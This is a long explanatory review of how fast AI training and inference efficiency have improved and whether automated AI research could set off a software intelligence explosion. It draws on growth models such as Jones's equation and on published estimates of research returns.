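Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. A small model could then match an older, larger one on a benchmark without matching its general ability, and the compute needed would seem to fall faster than it really did. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading labs had published their scores with ten on which they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first set, which is about a fifth of what the leading models gain in a year and could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would not detect training that raises scores on benchmarks in general and does little to improve real work.

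*Post-training*, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, is harder to allow for. It includes the reinforcement learning that teaches *reasoning models* to work through a problem before answering. The 2024 study leaves post-training out. The later studies capture some of its benefits, because it raises benchmark scores and time horizons, but there is little public data on the compute it uses. If researchers count the benefit but not the compute, they overstate the gain in efficiency.

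The few figures for post-training are rough. Epoch AI lists a one-off gain of about 10 times from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks, and gains of 5 to 30 times from individual techniques. Anthropic once informally estimated a gain of 3 times a year, without explaining the figure. If pre-training and post-training efficiency each improved threefold a year, the combined gain would be about 9 times a year, close to Anson Ho's guess. But the two gains multiply only if they are independent, which nobody has shown.

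Reasoning models further complicate the estimates because they use much more compute to answer each question, so some of the apparent saving in training compute has only moved to inference. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave this and benchmark-targeted training as reasons to think Scher's figure is too high. Scher replied that such estimates should include switches to better methods, like the earlier switch to transformers, but accepted that comparing models with very different inference compute might be improper.

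Finally, there may be no single rate to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that efficiency gains depend strongly on the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the gains for the first stage of training as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models. Studies that use models of different sizes would then get different rates even with perfect data.

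### Compute for running a trained model

Inference efficiency needs its own estimate. Developers publish little about the compute their models use per answer, but they publish prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) uses these prices, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws on its results.

One study tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. To keep changes in profit margins from distorting the trend, it used *open-weight* models, which any company can download and sell access to. It then divided out the improvement in hardware, about 1.3 times a year. The remaining fall was by a factor of 3.22 a year, or 1.17 log points, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The rate was also about 3 times a year on benchmarks of competition mathematics and software engineering,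 though it depended heavily on the score chosen. The data cover only April 2024 to November 2025 and a small number of models.

Raw prices have fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark and the score. These declines also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in what companies choose to charge, so they don't measure efficiency gains alone.

Tadepalli combines the GPQA figure with three estimates of training efficiency, one of them for image recognition, and gives the GPQA figure half the weight. The result is 0.92 log points a year, or a factor of 2.5 (range 1.5 to 7.5). One of the three training estimates, at 0.09 log points a year, is far below the others because it counts only gains that do not depend on scale.

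The inference rate of 3.2 and the training rate of about 3 can't be multiplied to show that AI becomes ten times as efficient every year, because part of the fall in inference compute comes from distillation and from training small models for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have to take that compute from other uses.

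## How much of the measured gain comes from better learning methods?

New learning methods probably account for only a small part of the recent fall in the compute needed for a given capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that better architectures and training methods, excluding the Transformer, have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. The yearly rates that researchers have measured would produce a total gain of between a few hundred and a million times over just six years.

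Anson Ho illustrates the puzzle by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, yet the two designs do not look very different. Better data explains part of the gain, as does training small models on the outputs of larger ones. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs, so their measured benefit grows as runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new.

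### Shifting the curve or making it steeper

On a graph of avoidable loss against training compute, with logarithmic axes, each training method traces a nearly straight line that slopes downwards. A new method that shifts the line to the left without changing its slope saves the same fraction of compute in every run. If the method also makes the line steeper, that fraction grows with the size of the run, and researchers call the gain *scale-dependent*.

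Suppose the avoidable loss is k₁/C^s₁ with the old method and k₂/C^s₂ with the new one, where C is training compute. Dividing the compute that the old method needs to match a new-method run by the compute of that run gives:

gain = (k₁/k₂)^(1/s₁) × C^(s₂/s₁ − 1)

If the slopes s₁ and s₂ are equal, the gain does not depend on C. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured slopes of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for *LSTMs* (long short-term memory networks), the kind of language network that Transformers began to replace in 2017. With those slopes, the gain grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

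Now imagine two new methods that are each three times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10²⁰ operations. One shifts the line, and the other steepens it as much as the Transformer did:

| Training compute | Gain from the shift | Gain from the steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3 | 0.5 |
| 10²⁰ | 3 | 3 |
| 10²² | 3 | 18 |
| 10²⁴ | 3 | 107 |

The second method would give a lab a one-time threefold gain if it stayed at 10²⁰ operations, but that advantage would grow 36-fold if the lab scaled up to 10²⁴, even without new discoveries. At 10¹⁸ operations this steeper method is worse than the one it replaces, so a researcher who tested it only at that scale would probably discard it.

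Most estimates of the yearly rate assume that compute requirements fall equally fast at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues noted that the requirements might be falling faster at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹, but had too little data to check.

### Comparing old and new networks

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 trend implies. They started with a small Transformer and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time, measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The parts included how the network encodes word order, the rescaling of signals between its layers, and the *optimiser* (the rule that turns errors into changes in the parameters). Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

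The gains also overlapped. Based on the product of the separate results, a modern Transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale, but the team measured 7.9 times. The team then included estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each token. That brought the total to about 76 times, still 290 times too small.

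The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, none above 29 million parameters. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A revised version compares the networks at two fixed levels of loss and reports 7.9-fold and 29-fold gains. Undoing four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 barely changed its slope, from 0.093 to 0.089, and switching to an older optimiser also made little difference.

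The team identified one other scale-dependent change, the move to Chinchilla's balance between model size and data, but calculated its effect from published scaling laws without testing it. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which reviews the first version of the paper, following this advice reduces efficiency very little at 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of about 10 or more at the scale of the largest recent runs.

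Extending the lines to 10²³ operations gave a total gain of more than 20,000 in the first version. The revised version stops at 1.3 × 10²², the scale it takes as typical of notable models in 2023, and gets 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Share of the total, in log points |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
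| Everything else tested, plus mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. Both improved how networks learn, but developers made each change only once, and most of the later growth in their value came from larger training runs. Forethought reports that, by the first version's figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose runs grew along the historical trend, but 155-fold for a developer whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the original switch to Transformers.

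A yearly rate of improvement also depends on which older method researchers use as the baseline. Suppose developers keep using the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design and enlarge their training runs about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It would not improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because the researchers assume that ordinary Transformers need twice as much compute as the mixture-of-experts design at every scale.

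### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The LSTM runs in the first version used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the result for 10²³ is an extrapolation over more than five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes become very large at that distance. In the revised version, changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, moves the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The Transformer and Chinchilla changes account for most of the gain throughout that range.

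Closer to the measured range, the lines agree reasonably well with other work. They imply that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 training scales. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimated a gain of 60 times, and another estimate the team cites is 20 to 50 times for runs of around 10¹⁹ operations.

A well-tuned large LSTM might fall less far behind than the comparison suggests, because researchers have spent years learning how to tune large Transformers and the team found very little published work on doing the same for LSTMs. But the study may underestimate how much other methods depend on scale. The team treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, while Forethought cites one paper that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. In both papers the gain kept growing with compute.

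The direction of the result is thus more certain than its size. The result also covers only the first stage of training and methods developed up to 2023. Anson Ho finds it suggestive but does not want to rely too heavily on one paper, and he would like the work repeated with much more compute. The closest thing to a follow-up in 2026 was designed to measure how much of the gain comes from data. It reached 10¹⁹ operations, but it compared only Transformer recipes from 2019 onwards, so it could not test the steeper slope.

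### The case for better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that come from datasets. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to the tasks developers use to test their models. Millidge also cites spending on data as evidence, putting the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it from AI labs.

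Anson Ho finds much of this persuasive. In February 2026 he noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. His main doubt comes from some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. The Qwen3 example is not a controlled comparison, because its dataset is larger as well as better.

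Millidge suggested testing this directly by training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran much the same test with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 dataset came from much larger web crawls, filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model. The researchers scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

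At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer model recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, which is less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate factors. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two effects as mostly independent, since adding them explains 88% of the variation in scores.

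Both factors could be quite different in large runs. Patel and Han point out that much research on architectures has gone into keeping very large training runs stable and within memory limits, which brings little benefit in a small test. Their factor for model recipes therefore probably understates what that research is worth to a leading lab. Their factor for data may overstate what filtering is worth, because a small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can still learn something from it.

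Experiments on filtering support this view. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many passes. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with four of the filtered versions than with the full text. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the full text eventually gave the lowest loss. Large enough models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been randomly shuffled.

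Mohri and colleagues predict from larger tests that training on an unfiltered collection of 240 trillion tokens could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ operations. Today's largest runs are around a thousand times smaller, so filters still help for now, but the best filter becomes less strict long before that point. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that small runs did best when trained on the top 3% of documents. It predicts that the best share at 10²³ operations would be the top 10% of one collection and the top 30% of another. Gains from filtering therefore depend on scale too, but they shrink as runs grow.

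Another possible objection is that Gundlach and colleagues explained most of the 22,000-fold gain with almost no contribution from data. One of the paper's co-authors replied, in an online discussion of Millidge's essay, that the paper measures how well models predict text, and that the relationship between this and performance on practical tasks is poorly understood. Both explanations could then be largely right, since growing scale could explain much of the gain in text prediction while better data explains much of the gain on benchmarks.

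Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about 1/600 of the original training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this reduction into rough factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips. These are guesses by someone who does not train language models, but in them, too, data accounts for more of the gain than learning methods.

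### Training on a larger model's outputs

Distillation distorts the measured gain because researchers usually count only the compute that trains the student model. If a lab uses 10²⁵ operations to train a teacher and then 3 × 10²³ to train a student that performs almost as well, the compute requirement seems to have fallen by a factor of 33, although the lab could not have made the student without the teacher. The same problem arises with any synthetic data from a larger model.

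Distillation also does not give the lab a better model than it already had. As Anson Ho explains, if no run has yet exceeded 10²⁵ operations, distillation lets smaller runs approach the capability of the largest run but does not make a 10²⁵-operation run more capable. With a learning method that was truly 33 times as efficient, the lab could match the old model using 3 × 10²³ operations, or use 10²⁵ to train a model that would previously have taken 3.3 × 10²⁶.

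Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason and still found a sixfold gain each year, so distillation cannot easily explain the whole trend. Excluding every distilled model is hard, however, because companies rarely publish how they made their training data. For example, Anson Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

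Savings of this kind should show up mainly in small models, and the largest savings are found there. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Training compute for the best models rose almost 5,000-fold and explained 80 to 90% of their performance.

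The study does not separate distillation from better data or other techniques. It also assumes that extra compute brings the same benefit in every period, so if newer methods make better use of large runs, part of their benefit will be attributed to scale.

### What each source offers when chips are fixed

A scale-independent method keeps its full value even if a lab's stock of chips is fixed. If automated researchers find ten such methods that each multiply effective compute by 1.5 and don't overlap, the lab's effective compute rises 58-fold. The record since 2018 suggests that such methods are hard to find and often overlap, but that record reflects human effort, and a much larger research workforce might find them faster.

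If training compute stopped growing, efficiency gains that came from enlarging training runs would stop growing too. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals min(A, C) × C. Better algorithms, A, help only until they reach the level of training compute, C. If C is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the lab gets more chips. A forecast that assumed past efficiency gains would continue under fixed compute would then be much too optimistic.

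But researchers may have found so many methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of smaller runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that many such methods exist.

A lab whose compute is fixed may also still have a lot of it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models took 31 million hours on more powerful chips. The innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, and its limited supply of chips was still large enough to benefit from them. Forethought adds that very large runs may make whole groups of new methods worth using. A lab that stopped adding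 chips at 10³² operations per run might therefore have far more left to discover than one that stopped at 10²⁷.

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning, but it is unclear whether its gains depend on scale. Training can reinforce success only if a model sometimes succeeds, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought therefore thinks the gains probably do depend on scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence. If they do, they too would slow with a fixed supply of chips, although a lab that already trains large models would keep the gains it has already made.

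Distillation would still let a lab run more copies of a capable model on the same chips. But to distil a model better than its current best, the lab would first have to train a better teacher, and that training would use the same chips.

How far training data can improve depends largely on where the improvement comes from. Cunningham and colleagues regard better filtering of web text as a one-time gain because the web contains a limited amount of good text. Automated researchers could reach that limit sooner by testing many selections of text, though this would take some compute. The supply of data from human experts does not depend on chips, but it is limited by how fast people can produce it. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning seem easier to expand because AI systems could help design them, although running the tasks takes inference compute. It is still uncertain whether AI can produce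 better data than experts can. Forethought expects data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion but not to prevent one.

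## When does research on efficiency speed itself up?

Research on efficiency speeds itself up when each gain adds research capacity faster than it makes the next gain harder to find. Most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion compare these two effects using an equation that economists developed to explain countries' economic growth.

### The Jones model

In the leading growth models of the early 1990s, doubling the number of researchers doubled the rate at which technology improved. But industrialised countries had expanded research for decades without their economies growing any faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a version that fits this evidence. Applied to AI, its central equation is:

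dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research input, the amount of research work going on at one time. The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much researchers lose by working in parallel, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. If λ is 1, they lose nothing. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

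growth rate of A = δ R^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers is constant and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if research input grows too. Suppose research input doubles every year, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3. The numerator then grows by 0.6 doublings a year. The denominator grows at the same rate if A doubles twice a year, because 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

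In general, efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research input. This ratio is the *returns to software research*, or r. When research input grows steadily, its cumulative total doubles as often as its yearly amount, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative input. Cunningham and colleagues show that we can estimate r from a past period of steady growth by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input.

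### Adding the feedback loop

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that A measures how much research each unit of compute produces. Doubling A then doubles R, so R = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, which forecasters often call a "fizzle".

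The condition applies only once research input grows with efficiency. The number of human researchers does not grow when software improves, so an r above 1 would not have caused runaway progress in the past. Applying an r measured on human researchers to automated ones also assumes that automation does not change λ or β.

Some of this literature defines r differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. This r passes 1 at the same point as λ/β, but the two usually differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, Ord's r is 1.3, while λ/β is 2.

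The simple condition also assumes that thinking is the only input to research. The condition is harder to meet if researchers need compute for experiments, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows, or if AI cannot do some research tasks. It is easier to meet if AI also speeds up other kinds of research and the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these wider effects in its model.

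### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

Arguments about whether progress will fizzle often turn on diminishing returns, a phrase that can refer to any of three claims:

- Each idea is harder to find than the last (β is above 0).
- Doubling research input at one moment less than doubles the speed of progress (λ is below 1).
- Progress slows down even when research input grows in proportion to efficiency (r is below 1).

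The value of r can be well above 1 even when ideas get harder to find and some parallel work is wasted. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3 again, doubling efficiency also doubles research input, which on its own would make progress 1.52 times as fast. Harder ideas cut that speed by 19%, so progress ends up 1.23 times as fast as before. If β were 0.75, harder ideas would cut the speed by 41%, and progress would be about 10% slower than before.

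There is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. This evidence shows that β is above zero, but not whether it is above λ in AI research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the difference with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If the one after that takes four and a half papers, four AI researchers finish it in just over a month. Each doubling takes 50% more papers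 than the last but has twice as many researchers working on it, so progress accelerates. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take a total of eight months.

In Forethought's other case, the number of papers needed for each doubling triples, from 2 to 6 to 18, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the number of papers only doubled each time, it would exactly cancel the doubling in the number of researchers, and the pace would stay constant. Nothing is lost to parallel work in this example, so λ is 1. The value of r is about 1.7 in the accelerating case and 0.6 when the number of papers triples.

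### How quickly do the doublings speed up?

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table gives all times in months and uses illustrative values of λ = 0.6 and six months for the first doubling.

| r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All doublings together |
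|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 15.3 | no finite total |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | no finite total |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 32 |

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes a constant fraction q < 1 of the time the previous one took, the whole infinite series of doublings takes a finite 6/(1 − q) months. That total is about seven and a half years for r = 1.2 and two years and eight months for r = 2.

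An r slightly above 1 gives slow acceleration. With r = 1.2, ten doublings take nearly four years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient, but progress is then only twice as fast as at the start. Efficiency would have to rise ten-billion-fold for progress to become ten times as fast, compared with about 2,200-fold if r = 2.

Whether r is above or below the threshold also makes little difference for the first few years. After two years, efficiency has risen 11-fold if r is 0.8 and 23-fold if r is 1.2. Estimates of efficiency progress differ so widely that observers could easily fail to tell these cases apart. After five years, the gains are about 140-fold and 65,000-fold, respectively.

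How quickly progress accelerates depends on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that parallel work wastes some effort. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about 37 months.

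Progress can be fast even when r is below 1, because it also depends on how fast the process starts. Full automation could suddenly and greatly enlarge the research workforce, and progress would jump even if it slowed down afterwards. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes one month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves roughly 30-fold in a little under a year.

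### What the infinite totals mean

If infinitely many doublings take a finite amount of time, efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. A mathematical model can describe the early stages of a process well and fail later, as exponential growth does for a population that eventually runs out of food. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, reaching zero when no further gain is possible. The time needed to train each new AI model would also limit how short each round of improvement could become.

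Even in theory, accelerating growth does not have to make efficiency infinite in a finite time. In the Jones model, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate. Ord considers an alternative in which each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. Growth is still faster than exponential, because each doubling takes less time than the last, roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But these times have no finite total, so efficiency stays finite at every date.

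The evidence for the Jones equation is mostly indirect. Forethought relies partly on *experience curves*. In industries such as aerospace and solar power, costs have fallen by a fairly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Production differs from research, and Forethought accepts that a different relationship could overturn its analysis. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve. The table is thus more useful for seeing how the outcome depends on r than for predicting dates.

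### Two routes from efficiency to research

The assumption that research input grows in proportion to efficiency, R = kA, most needs defending. A lab can turn efficiency into research by running more AI researchers or by training better ones.

Cheaper inference gives more copies on the same chips, so R rises in exact proportion to inference efficiency.

The number of copies could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to produce about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a human up to one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

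This estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's models. Forethought warns that the first ones may need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Until efficiency improved, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

If a training method becomes more efficient and a lab keeps the same training budget and model size, each copy of the resulting model costs the same to run but does better research. How much better is uncertain. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but they call this assumption "potentially questionable".

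The condition for acceleration is easy to adjust if the assumption is wrong. Suppose research input grows as A^s, so that doubling efficiency multiplies research by 2^s. The growth rate then varies as A^(sλ−β), and progress accelerates when s × r is above 1. The value of s depends on what the lab does with the gain:

| Use of the gain | s | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper inference, to run more copies | 1 | above 1 |
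| Cheaper training, to make a smaller model of the same ability | about 0.5 | above about 2 |
| Cheaper training, to make a better model of the same size | about 1 to 2 | above about 0.5 to 1 |

The figure for smaller models follows from Chinchilla's balance between model size and data. If training becomes four times as efficient and the gain is split evenly between the two, a lab can match its old model with half the parameters and half the tokens. Each copy then takes half as much compute to run, so the fourfold gain in training efficiency only doubles the number of automated researchers the lab can run with the same compute.

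The figure for better models combines two estimates that Cunningham and colleagues report. They treat the work of automated researchers as C^γ × K, where C is capability on Epoch AI's benchmark-based scale and K is inference compute. A 1% rise in training efficiency raises C by about 6.5%, and the exponent γ, which measures how much capability is worth compared with more inference compute, is between 0.15 and 0.3. Multiplying the two gives an s of roughly 1 to 2.

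This suggests that Chan and colleagues' assumption of proportionality is reasonable and perhaps cautious. But the calculation is rough, because the estimate of γ is several years old and combines studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

The r in the table must also refer to the right kind of efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that data on training or sample efficiency do not exactly fit a model in which efficiency means more research per unit of compute. According to Chan and colleagues, existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether the returns for inference efficiency are similar.

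A lab would probably pursue both kinds of gain together. Tadepalli points out that Jones-style models combine capability and efficiency in a single number. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* separates them in an illustrative scenario, in which AI researchers think at 120 times human speed and far exceed the best human experts in ability. Its authors say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

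Ord argues that a model based only on running more copies describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. It is a lower bound if extra copies are as useful as it assumes.

### Can many weaker researchers replace a better one?

Treating a better model as more copies of a weaker one seems to assume that enough weaker researchers could do whatever a stronger one can, which is plainly false for some problems. For example, a thousand people who cannot follow a proof are unlikely to find it together. Chan and colleagues also note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

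The Jones model can still hold despite this objection, because it needs only an exchange rate between the quality and quantity of researchers, which can be built up from small steps. Suppose that replacing a lab's researchers with slightly better ones makes progress 10% faster. With λ = 0.6, the lab could get the same result by hiring 17% more of the original researchers. Twenty-four such improvements in quality make progress about ten times as fast, which in the model is equivalent to having 46 times as many researchers. Actually hiring that many might never make progress that fast, but the forecast is still correct if every step in quality brings another 10%.

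Nobody knows whether steps in ability beyond the human range would be worth as much as steps within it. They might be worth more, because a researcher that had absorbed the whole scientific literature could easily find ideas that no person had been able to see. The historical record of ideas getting harder to find would then be a poor guide. They might also be worth less, if better researchers spent most of their time waiting for the same experiments. Forecasts based on human researchers would underestimate acceleration in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

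There is also a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ were constant at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and adding more would always speed it up further. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, usually over several rounds.

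Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. If these improve at least as fast as research input grows, the usual condition still holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, progress can still accelerate, but it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising. In this model, self-sustaining acceleration on fixed inputs still requires an r of at least 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees it.

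Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything existing copies know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

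A lab could avoid some of these losses by running each copy faster instead of running more copies. One researcher who thinks twice as fast can do the thinking of two without duplicating anyone's work, although the experiments take as long as before.

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling directly. Experimenters would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and the same amount of time. They could see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Because every group would start from the same software, the results would help distinguish between the losses due to parallel work (λ) and the growing difficulty of finding ideas (β).

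## What returns to research effort have been measured?

Published central estimates of r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, lie between about 0.8 and 4. Most are a little above 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but almost all of their uncertainty intervals extend both above and below it. The estimates also come from years when researchers' compute kept growing, so applying them to a fixed stock of chips requires several corrections, some large enough to move r across the threshold.

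### An estimate from the raw numbers

When efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli applies this formula to inference efficiency.

The growth rate of efficiency, in log points a year, gives half the weight to the GPQA price data (1.17) and a sixth each to language-model training (0.99), image recognition (0.92) and scale-independent gains (0.09):

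0.5 × 1.17 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09)/6 = 0.92

For research input, Tadepalli uses the number of staff at leading AI companies since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, or 0.85 log points. Epoch AI's data on AI labs show 2.4-fold growth, or 0.88. With a middle value of 0.86:

r = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

Staff numbers doubled 1.24 times a year, and efficiency doubled 1.33 times a year. Each doubling of research input therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

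The 95% interval is wide, from 0.45 to 2.52, mostly because the growth rate of efficiency is uncertain. The GPQA figure alone would give an r of 1.36, while the scale-independent figure alone would give 0.10. Tadepalli also acknowledges that the growth rates cover different periods. The GPQA prices are recent, but the training estimates go back to 2012. If labs grew more slowly in those earlier years, dividing the old efficiency gains by recent staff growth underestimates r.

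### Estimates from different fields

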